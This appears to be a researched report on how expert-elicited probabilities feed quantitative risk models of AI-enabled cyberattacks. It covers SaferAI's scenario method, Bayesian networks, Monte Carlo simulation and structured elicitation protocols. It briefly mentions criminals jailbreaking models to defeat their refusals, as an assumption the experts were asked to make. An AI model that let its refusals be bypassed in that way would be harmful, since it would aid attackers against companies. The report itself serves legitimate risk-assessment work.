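# Expert-elicited scenario probabilities in frontier AI risk models

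## What is an elicited scenario probability, and why do AI risk models need one?

An elicited probability is one that an analyst gets by questioning people under a set procedure instead of by counting events. Risk analysts fall back on such probabilities when there are few or no past events to count, and some now use them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. For example, an analyst might ask an expert to suppose that a criminal group has already tricked its way into a large company's computer systems and has full use of a language model. In this scenario, the hardest security puzzle that the model can reliably solve is one that took the fastest human team about two hours. The expert then estimates how likely the group is to get working malware onto the company's systems.

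In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) put questions of this form to cybersecurity experts in a two-hour online workshop. The puzzles were five of the 40 hacking exercises in Cybench, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). The fastest human teams took 7 minutes to solve the easiest of the five and five and a half hours to solve the hardest. The organisers told the experts that without a language model the group would succeed 25% of the time, a figure professional forecasters had supplied for another study. The experts estimated that the models of late 2024 raised the chance to between 30% and 35%.

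The malware step belongs to a harm scenario, a defined sequence of steps from a source of danger to a measurable harm. This scenario has six components. The first two are the number of criminal groups that would attack an S&P 500 company in this way and the number of attempts each would make in a year. The next three are the steps a group must complete: getting in through targeted phishing emails, building and installing the malware, and moving through the network to steal data or money or collect a ransom. The last is the dollar damage from each successful attack. Each component is a risk factor. The baseline risk is the estimated risk when AI gives attackers no significant help, and the uplift is the change from that baseline when attackers have a model of a stated capability.

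### Risk as a list of triplets

The scenario format goes back to a definition by two nuclear-safety consultants. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, split the question "what is the risk?" into three: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? An answer is a list of triplets,

R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, i = 1, 2, …, N,

where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it would do. Because no list is ever complete, they added one more entry for everything the analyst has not thought of, and argued that this entry too should get a probability.

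Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common formula "probability times consequence". Take a 10% yearly chance of losing $100 million and a 0.1% chance of losing $10 billion. Both products are $10 million a year, yet few companies would treat the two risks as the same problem. Kaplan and Garrick preferred a curve that gives the probability of reaching or exceeding each level of damage. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step method, developed at the research organisation SaferAI, that does multiply frequency, probability and harm. However, it multiplies whole distributions rather than single numbers, so the result is still a curve.

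The probabilities in the middle of such a scenario are conditional: each is the chance of one thing on the assumption that certain others have already happened. The 25% for malware assumes that the phishing has worked. It does not mean that a quarter of all attacks get that far. If phishing succeeded in one attempt out of ten, the chance of passing both steps would be 0.10 × 0.25, or 2.5%. For three steps A, B and C the chance of completing the chain is

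P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B),

where the bar means "given".

Murray, Papadatos and their co-authors also asked the workshop experts to assume that the group could access the model's capabilities, either by jailbreaking it (prompting it in ways that defeat its refusals) or by holding its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The workshop did not estimate how likely the group is to get this access, which is a separate factor. If the malware step succeeds 35% of the time with the model and 25% without, and only half of the groups get access, the average success rate is 30%, and the uplift is 5 percentage points instead of 10. Quoting the 35% without its conditions therefore makes the experts' claim sound more alarming than it was.

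### A degree of belief, often about a frequency

People have argued for centuries over what a probability is, so Kaplan and Garrick gave the two main ideas separate names. A frequency is the result of repeated trials, such as the share of heads in 10,000 tosses, and anyone can measure it in principle. A probability is a person's degree of belief, expressed as a number. They defined the scale using an imaginary basket of 1,000 numbered coupons, well mixed. A probability of 0.632 is how confident you would be of drawing number 632 or lower. A person who gives a horse a 0.632 probability of winning tomorrow therefore means something definite, even though the race will take place only once.

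Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, later set out three ways to state a likelihood. A frequency suits situations that repeat. A probability suits a single event, and his example was a mission to Mars. If a situation could repeat but nobody has run the trials, the analyst can state a probability distribution over the unknown frequency. The malware question is of this third kind, because many groups make many attempts and some true success rate exists, but no one has measured it. A deliberate epidemic is closer to a single event, like the Mars mission.

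A single percentage can hide how unsure an expert is about the underlying success rate. One expert may answer 25% because she is nearly sure that one group in four succeeds. Another may answer 25% because he thinks the true rate is either 5% or 45%, and considers each equally likely. Both face chance variation, because even a known success rate doesn't tell them whether the next group will succeed. The second expert also has a great deal of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. More evidence would reduce the epistemic uncertainty but not the chance variation.

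Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) write in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that uncertainty about advanced AI is mainly epistemic. Historical data are lacking, and outside researchers mostly cannot examine the models' weights. Developers train models by optimising them on huge amounts of data, without a blueprint of their internal logic, so even developers have trouble predicting what a model will do in a new setting.

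An elicited probability depends on which experts are asked as well as on the evidence, which is one reason the procedure for questioning them gets so much attention. The experts in the Cybench workshop read the same task descriptions, but their estimates still diverged widely. Real panels fall far short of the standard set by Kaplan and Garrick, who held, following the physicist E. T. Jaynes, that two rational observers with the same information must assign the same probability.

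### Why there is so little to count

Frequency data are counts of how often an event happened among a known number of opportunities. Analysts have assembled large collections of cyberattacks that involved AI, and Murray, Barrett and their co-authors cite one study that drew on more than 12,000 incidents. But nobody knows how many attempts failed or went unnoticed, so the total number of attempts is unknown. Incident records also rarely state what part AI played. A company that finds malware on its servers usually cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote it, let alone whether the attackers would have managed without the model. The baseline is hard to estimate too, because good counts are often missing even for attacks without AI, as Touzet and her co-authors point out. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a baseline for the SaferAI cyber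 models that combines threat intelligence, historical cases and expert review.

The few counts that exist go out of date quickly. By the time anyone has compiled a success rate for one set of models, attackers have moved on to newer ones. The o1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet models that served as the state of the art in the Cybench workshop have already been superseded. Attackers also learn. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, where attackers use the failure of their first 100 attempts to design the next one, so the attempts are not repeated trials of the same thing.

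The worst events have not happened, which is itself evidence about how likely they are. For biological weapons, Murray and colleagues note that the absence of attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk. Such limits tend to be loose, however. When the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* appeared in 1975, American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without a fuel melt. If the true chance of a melt had been 1.5% per reactor per year, there would still have been about a one in twenty chance of seeing no melts in that time. The study's estimate was one in 20,000 per reactor per year, some 300 times lower, and the operating record could not show which figure was closer to the truth.

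The engineers therefore had to estimate the probability another way, and their method is the ancestor of today's AI risk models. In the 1950s, some reactor experts had refused to put a number on a major accident because doing so would suggest that the probability could be known (Bartel, 2016, *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*). The 1975 Reactor Safety Study broke the accident into smaller events. An event tree starts from an initial failure, such as a burst pipe, and branches forward according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts from a failed system and works backward, through AND and OR gates, to the faults that could have caused it. The team had records for pumps, pipes, valves and operator errors, so it could calculate the chance of a meltdown that no one had seen. The method needed good data and engineers able to think of every important sequence, which the U.S.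 Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since called "a tall order for an accident that had never happened before". Reviewers led by the physicist Hal Lewis praised the method in 1978 but found that the study had understated its uncertainties, and in January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down after a small loss of coolant, a type of accident whose importance the study had been the first to show.

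AI risk modellers use the same trees as nuclear engineers but lack comparable records of past failures. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) name the 1975 study as an inspiration, but they warn that the classical method assumes analysts can specify in advance how a system might fail. That assumption is reasonable for a cooling system but much less so for a general-purpose model that anyone can use for any purpose, and the field has no agreed best method for handling the difference. Where a nuclear engineer would look up a failure rate, an AI modeller often has to ask an expert for an estimate. Whether such an estimate can replace a rate based on counted failures is disputed separately.

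### Why a test score is not a risk estimate

Capability tests are the only plentiful kind of AI data, but they can't replace the missing component records because they measure hazard rather than risk. Kaplan and Garrick defined a hazard as a source of danger, while a risk includes the chance that the danger turns into damage. The ocean, for example, is a hazard, but crossing it in a rowboat is a great risk and crossing it on the *Queen Elizabeth* is a small one. A model that can write exploits is likewise a hazard. How much harm follows depends on factors that capability tests don't measure, including who wants to use the model, whom they attack, how well the target defends itself and what else the attackers need.

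Capability results and risk estimates are in different units. A Cybench result is a number of puzzles solved, while a risk estimate is an amount of harm, in dollars or deaths, with a probability attached. Murray and colleagues criticize the safety documentation for OpenAI's o1 because it reports many separate measurements of biological capability without translating them into real-world risk. The SaferAI methodology paper observes that the safety frameworks of the leading AI companies likewise set thresholds for capabilities rather than risks.

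A model's score and the risk it poses can also change separately. If phishing is the step that stops most groups, a model that gets better at writing malware may change the total risk very little. If more criminals start using an existing model, the risk grows even though the model's score is unchanged.

The score also depends on how testers run the model. In the original Cybench tests, no model working without guidance solved a puzzle that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. When UK government testers ran several of the same models with their own supporting software, all of them could reliably solve most of the puzzles that had taken the fastest team up to 32 minutes.

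Benchmark scores are still useful as an input. When experts condition their estimates on a measurable sign of capability, usually a benchmark result, risk modellers call that sign a key risk indicator. In the opening question, the indicator is the two-hour puzzle, and the expert has to judge what success on the puzzle implies about the crime, because the benchmark doesn't measure that.

### Scenario estimates, whole-outcome panels and p(doom)

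Most people who have seen a probability of AI catastrophe have seen something quite different from an elicited scenario probability. In early September 2026, for example, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Harford (2026) quotes the remark in full in *The problem with P(doom)*. It spread around the world, and CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* that it followed a colleague's resignation over similar concerns.

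Insiders call such a figure p(doom), and *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects several. Elon Musk has said around 20%, the Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei 10 to 25%, and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy 99.99%. These figures refer to different events, since some people mean extinction by "doom" and others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Geoffrey Hinton, who offers 10 to 20% himself, told CNN that anyone giving such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Harford objects that a forecast needs an objective measure and a deadline, and that waiting for the deadline is an unsatisfactory way to test a forecast of human extinction.

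A panel can also estimate a whole outcome under a set procedure. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which panel members estimate, see or discuss one another's reasons, and estimate again. Its 272 experts gave a probability distribution for the severity of each type of harm over five years, under two assumptions about how much effort goes into prevention. In Scribner's chart of the results, the chance of catastrophic harm from cyberattacks and weapons between 2025 and 2030 is 21% if business continues on its present path. This estimate has a defined period and a stated condition, but it doesn't show the steps that lead to the catastrophe. A reader who finds 21% too high cannot tell whether the panel expects many attackers, weak defences or enormous damage per attack.

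A step-by-step scenario estimate states each of those judgements separately. A critic can then dispute the phishing rate without disputing the rest, and an analyst can replace a single guess when data become available. Splitting one guess into six does not turn it into a measurement, though, and errors can build up along the chain. From here on, this report focuses mainly on step-by-step estimates and uses whole-outcome panels as a comparison. It leaves out personal figures for extinction because they have no set procedure to examine.

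## How does a step-by-step harm scenario become a risk figure?

SaferAI's method estimates a scenario's expected damage per year, mostly by multiplying its risk factors together. Most of the effort goes into deciding what to multiply and how to carry the experts' uncertainty through to the result. Murray and colleagues divide the method into six steps: choose the scenarios, split them into risk factors, set the baseline, pick indicators, elicit estimates of AI's effect, and combine the estimates.

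### Choosing nine scenarios out of hundreds

Murray and colleagues describe a scenario by its actor, target and vector (the type of attack). They take the options for each from existing sources where they can. The actors come from a RAND Corporation scale that runs from OC1, an amateur's attempt, to OC5, a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. The targets come from American and British government lists of critical infrastructure, and the vectors come from a study of real incidents. These options form 560 combinations, far too many to model.

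The modellers first drop the implausible combinations, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence target, and favour attacks that have been common in the past. Among the rest they look for scenarios in which a language model would make a difference. It might supply a skill that the attackers lack, let them do much more of what they already do, or make a new kind of attack possible. Cybersecurity experts check the selection. SaferAI ended up with nine cyber scenarios:

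| Attacker | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Phishing and email fraud |
| OC2 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Data theft and extortion |
| OC2 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Theft of login details for resale |
| OC3 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Denial of service |
| OC3 | Small businesses | Ransomware |
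| OC3 | Large businesses | Ransomware |
| OC4 | Small infrastructure facilities | Sabotage |
| OC4 | Large infrastructure facilities | Sabotage |
| OC5 | Government, defence and communications | Espionage |

The modellers included a pair of ransomware scenarios and a pair of sabotage scenarios so that they could look for signs that AI lets the same attackers take on bigger and better-defended victims.

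Familiar attacks are easier to estimate, but choosing them biases the set of scenarios against new ones. Murray and colleagues concede this, but argue that their models cover only the next 12 months, when wholly new combinations, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with an AI-driven worm, will probably make up a small part of the total. This argument becomes weaker as AI improves faster.

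### Splitting a scenario into factors

Each scenario has the same basic form:

expected annual damage = N × A × P × D,

where N is the number of actors, A the attempts each makes in a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds and D the average damage per success. SaferAI keeps N and A apart because AI could affect them differently. It might attract new criminals, or it might let the existing ones work faster.

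P is the chance of completing every step, which is the product of the steps' conditional probabilities, as before.

In an invented scenario, 100 actors each make 10 attempts a year. An attempt has four steps, with success probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, each assuming that the earlier steps have worked. The chance of completing all four is 0.03, so the 1,000 attempts produce 30 successes on average. If each success causes $200,000 in damage, the total is $6 million a year.

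It's easy to forget that each step's probability assumes the earlier steps succeeded, and forgetting this changes the answer. Suppose half the actors are skilled and succeed at each step 80% of the time, while the other half succeed 20% of the time. The average success rate for each of the first two steps, taken separately, is 50%. The chance of passing both is 34%, rather than the 25% found by multiplying those averages, because most of the actors who pass the first step are skilled. An expert who remembers the condition should therefore answer 68% for the second step.

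Some steps can succeed in more than one way, and the modeller needs a rule for combining the ways. If two methods would work 40% and 30% of the time, there are three possibilities:

- AND: the attacker needs both methods to work. The probability is p₁ × p₂, or 0.12.
- OR: the attacker can try both and needs only one to work. The probability is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), or 0.58.
- CHOICE: the attacker can try only one, perhaps because a second attempt would risk exposure. The probability is c₁p₁ + c₂p₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the chances of picking each method. If the attacker is equally likely to pick either, this is 0.35.

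Treating this CHOICE as an OR would inflate the step's probability by about two-thirds. Applying the OR rule to whole routes that share a step also overstates the chance of success. If both methods lead to the same final step, which works half the time, the chance of success is 0.58 × 0.5, or 0.29. Calculating each route's probability to the end before applying the rule gives 0.32, because the shared step is counted as two separate chances.

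Modellers must judge how finely to split a scenario. SaferAI's modellers keep splitting until they think an expert could estimate each part. They leave out steps that help the attacker but aren't necessary, and they avoid counting the same failure twice. Finer steps are easier to judge and to match with a benchmark, and they show where an attack is most likely to fail. But they also require the modeller to list particular ways of carrying out a step, and the list will miss some of the real ones. With a broader step, such as whether a state-backed group would get into a network, an expert can draw on a general sense of how often such groups succeed.

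Many of the 22 experts at a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues doubted that the available data justify much detail in a risk model. When there is little evidence, a detailed model can look more accurate than it is, because its result depends heavily on assumptions that nobody can check.

### Setting the baseline and adding AI

The $6 million in the example is a baseline figure. To test whether expert review would catch mistakes in such figures, SaferAI's analysts altered three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario, rewrote the reasons given for them to match, and warned the reviewer that some values might be false.

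The reviewer objected to all three values, but the test was not demanding. The analysts had raised one of the probabilities from 50% to 85%. He called the new values "probably a little high" and suggested 60%. The analysts' own range for that step was 20% to 90%, which included the false figure. In their notes on all three values, they also warned that the source material is weak.

The next task is to choose an indicator for each factor. Red-teaming (in which experts try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model) and trials that compare people working with and without AI would give the most thorough evidence, but they are expensive and their results go out of date with each new model. Murray and colleagues instead chose benchmarks that the best models had not yet mastered, that researchers accept, and whose tasks resemble the step in question. They also wanted tasks they could rank by difficulty,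 so that one hard task could stand for all the easier ones.

The cyber risk models use Cybench and BountyBench, a benchmark made from 40 real software flaws that people had reported for rewards. Neither measures how well an AI model deceives people, so for a phishing step the experts have to extrapolate from a quite different skill.

The experts then answer questions like those in the Cybench workshop for each factor in turn. A model counts as able to solve a task if it succeeds more than nine times out of ten. SaferAI aims for about five levels of difficulty per factor and interpolates between them, so an analyst can look up the values that match a new model's score. In the small-business ransomware scenario, ten factors at five levels require 50 estimates from each expert in each round of a Delphi-style panel. To shorten the list, SaferAI skips probabilities with a baseline above 85%, because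 AI could raise them by less than a fifth.

Suppose the experts in the invented example think a certain model would raise each success rate by 20%, to 0.6, 0.48, 0.36 and 0.6, and the number of attempts by half, to 15 a year. The chance of completing the chain is then 6.2%, so 1,500 attempts produce about 93 successes and about $18.7 million in damage, 3.1 times the baseline. No single change was large, but four increases of 20% multiply to 2.07, and the extra attempts multiply that by 1.5. The wording of the question matters a good deal, because the damage would have been $44 million if the experts had meant 20 percentage points instead of 20%.

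### From an expert's range to a curve

For each factor, an expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and her confidence that the truth lies between those two values. Many probability distributions could fit those four numbers, so SaferAI picks a family of distributions and finds the member that fits best.

For a probability it uses the beta distribution. The density at a value p is proportional to

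p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1),

where α and β set the shape and p runs from 0 to 1, which rules out impossible answers such as 110%. Suppose that an expert's best guess for the third step is 30%, and that she is 90% sure the true rate lies between about 14% and 56%. A beta distribution with α = 4 and β = 8 fits her answers almost exactly. Its peak is at 30%, but its mean, α/(α + β), is 33%, because her range stretches further up than down. Using the mean instead of the best guess raises the baseline from $6 million to about $6.7 million. When several factors have lopsided ranges of this kind, simply multiplying the best guesses can understate the expected damage considerably.

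Dollar amounts and numbers of attackers have no natural upper limit. For these SaferAI uses the PERT distribution, a beta distribution stretched to run from a minimum a to a maximum b, with its peak at m. Its mean is

μ = (a + 4m + b)/6.

A minimum of $50,000, a peak of $150,000 and a maximum of $550,000 give the example's mean of $200,000. The fitting procedure places the minimum and maximum wherever the curve best matches the expert's range, so they are not her own lowest and highest plausible values.

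A PERT curve has a fixed maximum, but losses from real attacks can be many times larger than usual. If one successful attack in 1,000 cost $1 billion, it would add $1 million to the average loss, five times the $200,000 that the expert had in mind. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average loss, not the spread of individual losses. They say this probably understates the total where rare losses are enormous, and they recommend modelling such losses separately.

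### Networks and simulation

SaferAI represents each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each box stands for an uncertain event or quantity and each arrow shows that one affects another. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting box. Each box holds the probabilities of its possible values, given the values of the boxes that point to it. In the cyber models, arrows run from the benchmark score to factors such as the steps and the number of actors, so when an analyst changes the score, the probabilities in the boxes that depend on it change too. To account for the mixture of skilled and unskilled actors described above, a modeller could also add a box for the attackers' skill, with arrows to several steps.

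The final distribution would be difficult to work out with algebra, so a computer approximates it by repeated sampling, called Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws one value at random for each factor, multiplies the values and records the result, typically repeating this thousands of times. The values multiplied together all come from the same expert, so if an expert is consistently optimistic or pessimistic, the results reflect that.

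Two possible draws for the invented example might look like this:

| | Actors | Attempts each | Step probabilities | Damage per success | Annual damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw A | 80 | 8 | 0.45, 0.35, 0.25, 0.4 | $150,000 | $1.5 million |
| Draw B | 130 | 12 | 0.55, 0.45, 0.4, 0.6 | $260,000 | $24.1 million |

Each factor in draw B is less than twice as large as in draw A, but the total is 16 times as large. Modest uncertainty about each factor can therefore produce great uncertainty about the result.

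After enough draws, the analyst can take the share that exceeded, say, $10 million as the probability that average annual damage exceeds that amount. Damage in any particular year can differ from the average. If the values in the example were exactly right, there would be 30 successes a year on average, but one year might have 22 and another 38. SaferAI leaves out this chance variation to keep the model simple, which matters little when successes are frequent. But if an attack succeeded only once in 30 years, most years would have no damage and the rare bad year would have 30 times the average.

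In a product, raising any one factor by 20% raises the total by 20%, but some factors could change more than others. A success rate of 0.5 can at most double, whereas the number of actors has no such limit. Murray and colleagues expect that improving the estimates of quantities will at first be more worthwhile than improving those of probabilities.

### What the multiplication assumes

Multiplying the steps assumes that an attack fails if any one of them fails. Real attackers sometimes skip a step, or partly succeed at it and carry on. If half of the attacks in the example could do without the third step, that step's effective success rate would rise from 0.3 to 0.65, and the baseline damage from $6 million to $13 million. Each uncertain step added to a chain lowers the result, so a modeller who includes too many will make the attack look harder than it is.

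Leaving out a route also makes the figure too low. Modellers normally allow for this with a leak term, a small extra probability that the event happens through a cause not in the diagram. Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity, though they accept that they have not included every path to success. In the example, a 1% chance that an attempt succeeds by another route would raise the damage by roughly a third, to about $7.9 million.

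Assuming fixed defences, by contrast, biases the estimate upward. In its cyber models, SaferAI gives attackers better tools but leaves victims' protection unchanged, reasoning that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster. If victims responded by halving the success rate of one step, the $18.7 million figure would fall to $9.3 million. Jackson and colleagues point out that attackers and defenders react to one another both during an attack and from month to month, so one representative attack may not describe even a year.

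SaferAI's method can be compared with the framework in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), which gives defences their own boxes in a Bayesian network. Analysts can update each box as conditions change, using historical data where they exist and expert opinion where they don't. But a standard Bayesian network cannot contain loops, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders responding to each other. The table inside each box also grows quickly as causes are added. A yes-or-no event with ten yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations.

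The most doubtful assumption may be that the factors vary independently. Suppose 50 actors with a 1% success rate and 150 actors with a 5% success rate are equally likely. The averages are 100 actors and 3%, as in the example, and multiplying them gives $6 million in damage. But the first possibility means $1 million in damage and the second means $15 million, so the expected damage is $8 million. It is plausible that the number of actors rises with the success rate, because profitable crime attracts more criminals. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model this link.

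Jackson and colleagues write that assuming the factors are independent is "rarely justified", since a language model that is good at one part of an attack tends to be good at the others. Tying the estimates to a benchmark score accounts for some of this dependence. To account for the rest, experts would have to judge how strongly each pair of factors is correlated. Ten factors have 45 pairs, and guesses about so many could add more uncertainty than they remove.

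Dependence can also lower a result. If the same defence would stop both methods in the OR rule above, the second method adds little, and the 58% could be as low as 40%.

### Why the total is a lower bound

Even if all nine cyber models were exactly right, their sum would fall short of the total damage, because scenarios outside the nine add to it. Nobody knows how much of the total the nine cover, but it is probably more than nine out of 560 would suggest, because SaferAI picked common and damaging combinations and many of the 560 hardly ever occur. SaferAI's list also lacks the catch-all entry that Kaplan and Garrick wanted.

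Murray and colleagues wanted a total to compare with a limit on acceptable risk. But they found that scenarios had to be quite detailed before anyone could estimate them credibly, so they covered fewer scenarios. The resulting figure is a lower bound on total risk, which is still useful for comparing defences or showing that a risk is already above some limit. It can't show that a risk is below a limit, which a company or regulator needs to know before calling a model safe.

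The sum is a lower bound on the amount of damage only if the figures for the nine scenarios are not too high. It is not a lower bound on the uplift, because AI could draw criminals from an unmodelled type of attack into a modelled one. A fall elsewhere would then partly cancel the increase in the nine models.

### Would it be better to ask for the total?

Because so many assumptions separate the experts' estimates from the final risk figure, it may be better to ask experts for that figure directly. In the comments on SaferAI's forum post about the method, a reader named Fabien suggested giving cybersecurity experts a detailed description of a new model and asking them for the median annual damage. Fabien guessed that this would be more accurate.

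*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reports direct estimates of this kind. Respondents estimated the probability that at least one worm, a program that spreads by itself, would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026. When they assumed that a particular AI capability was widely available, the median probability roughly tripled, and the median estimate of total annual damage rose two- to fivefold.

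Fabien argued that an expert who thinks about the total can allow for things that the multiplication leaves out. More attackers may take up a profitable crime, victims may spend more on defence as their losses mount, and governments may step in. Defenders may use the same models to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Any of these could change the total a great deal, so Fabien preferred an estimate that took them into account, even if it was less transparent.

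Jakub Kryś of SaferAI replied that experts in its workshops had found narrow questions easier to reason about and agree on. He also cited older research in favour of splitting an estimate into parts, but he was not sure that the gain in accuracy remains once the parts are multiplied together. His other reason for splitting the estimate was that a single total doesn't show where the risk comes from, which defenders need to know when they decide what to protect first.

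Fabien did not count easy agreement as an advantage. He argued that if experts agree on every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and that the organisers hide this disagreement by choosing the model themselves. Kryś answered that experts may differ about a total because they are picturing different attacks, and that narrow questions make such misunderstandings less likely. He granted that averaging over the many attacks experts picture might have some value, but said SaferAI had not tested this.

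Fabien seems right that consensus on the parts is no evidence that the modeller has put them together correctly. The older research supports decomposition, but on much easier tasks. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions. Estimates built from parts were more accurate than direct ones, and more consistent when the students took the questionnaire again. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Denniston and Gordon randomly assigned 151 people to receive a problem either whole or in parts. Decomposition helped most when people knew little about the subject, which is encouraging for its use in AI risk models.

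The business students' answers did not go into a long product like SaferAI's, though. Their method used a related event B to estimate the chance of A:

P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B).

This is a weighted average, so the result always lies between the two conditional estimates, and random errors tend to shrink. Random errors can grow when estimates are multiplied together. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* derives a formula in which the random error of the combined estimate depends on the characteristics of its parts, so splitting a question may not help.

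The invented example has seven factors. If each estimate is typically off by a factor of 1.5 and the errors are unrelated, the product will typically be off by a factor of about 2.9. If all seven errors lean the same way, it will be off by a factor of 17. Asking experts directly for the overall figure would be more accurate if their guesses usually came closer than the product does, but nobody in the exchange could say whether they do. Kryś wrote that SaferAI would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use the direct ones to find where its models are unrealistic, but that it had so far lacked the experts' time and the money to pay them.

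## How are experts questioned, and can their calibration set their weight?

Experts' time is scarce, so panel organisers try to get the best possible answer to each question. If they simply called ten specialists into a meeting and asked for a number, the answer would suffer from familiar errors. People stay close to the first figure they think of (anchoring), give way to senior or forceful colleagues (dominance), and state ranges that are too narrow (overconfidence). Touzet and colleagues add that an expert may overrate a kind of failure that has recently been in the news.

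Hemming, Burgman and colleagues say in *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol* that structured procedures reduce such biases and make the answers more accurate. Their guide is for conservation scientists, who still mostly question experts informally, perhaps because a structured procedure takes time and money.

### Delphi and IDEA

The Delphi method dates to work Dalkey and Helmer published in 1963. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists its core principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled contact between experts. Anonymous feedback gives a junior analyst less reason to defer to a professor, because she doesn't know which answer is the professor's.

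SaferAI follows a Delphi-style procedure called the IDEA protocol, after its four stages:

1. Investigate: each expert studies the material and makes a private estimate, with reasons.
2. Discuss: the experts look at one another's estimates and talk them over with a facilitator, ideally without knowing whose is whose.
3. Estimate: each expert privately makes a second estimate.
4. Aggregate: the organiser combines the second estimates using a formula.

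Unlike a committee, the group doesn't have to agree. Murray and colleagues explain that the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and encourage critical thinking. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, which used IDEA to predict whether social science findings would replicate, likewise notes that no one has to accept a consensus when a formula combines the estimates. The choice of formula can change the result.

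Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the procedure on questions about natural resources. The pooled answers were almost always better than those of individuals, which is a good reason to ask several people, but many simpler procedures also do that. The discussion and second round, which are more specific to IDEA, helped to remove misunderstandings and improved the estimates further.

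Discussion doesn't clear up every misunderstanding, though. In SaferAI's Cybench workshop, the experts had seven and a half minutes to make a first estimate for each puzzle, five minutes to discuss it and two and a half to revise. Two of them still misread the question. The organisers confirmed this only in conversations after the workshop, and then left those two experts' answers out of the results.

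### Four questions for every number

SaferAI's experts give four figures for each risk factor, in the order set by the IDEA format: lowest plausible value, highest plausible value, best guess, and confidence that the truth lies between the limits. For the malware step, an expert might answer 15%, 60%, 35% and "80% sure".

The questions about the limits come first because of anchoring. Someone who has already written down 35% tends to put the limits close to it. Starting with the limits forces experts to think of reasons why the figure could be very low or very high.

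IDEA's fourth question, which asks the expert how confident she is in the range she has chosen, is meant to reduce overconfidence. The usual alternative is to fix the confidence in advance by asking for a range that she is, say, 90% sure of. Haran, in a dissertation on the problem, reports that such ranges typically contain the right answer only about half the time.

Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested the four questions on specialists in public health and ecology. In three studies, with 21, 24 and 34 participants, ranges that should have contained the truth 80% of the time did so 68.1% of the time. The experts were still overconfident by about 12 percentage points, but this is much less than the 40-point gap Haran describes. In two of the studies, four questions seemed to work better than three with a fixed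 confidence level. The difference was 0.61 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 1.18), so the benefit could be large or close to zero.

Even when asked the four questions, an expert who says "80% sure" may be wrong nearly one time in three. SaferAI fits its probability curves to the confidence its experts state. If those cybersecurity experts are as overconfident as the ecologists and epidemiologists were, the curves are too narrow, and so is the range of the final risk figure.

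### Nine experts out of 43

SaferAI's largest human panel worked on one of its nine cyber scenarios, the ransomware attack on a small business. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports that the organisers approached 43 cybersecurity experts who had a track record in the field or had taken part in similar studies, and that nine accepted.

The experts completed the first round alone and in their own time. They then discussed one another's figures and reasons in an online workshop led by superforecasters, generalists selected for their record of accurate predictions. Afterwards they made their final estimates alone. Each of the 50 estimates consisted of four numbers, so the two rounds required up to 400 numbers per person, plus written reasons.

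Computer security specialists may not be used to thinking in probabilities, so SaferAI's method includes advice on forecasting, carefully worded questions and simple calibration exercises. Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a person gives to claims and how often those claims turn out true. If a well-calibrated person gives a probability of 80% to each of a hundred claims, about 80 of them are true.

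The nine experts were a convenience sample, as SaferAI acknowledges, and the other 34 might have answered differently. People who agree to weeks of work on AI risk may be more worried about it than their colleagues, or have more spare time. The Cybench workshop had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Of the 20 people invited, 11 accepted and only seven answered every question, although the session took just two hours and the organisers offered $200 to those who could accept payment.

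Fatigue is another danger. Murray and colleagues estimate that one scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work. They keep the same experts for the whole scenario, because estimating one factor helps with the next, and they spread the questions out to avoid exhausting them.

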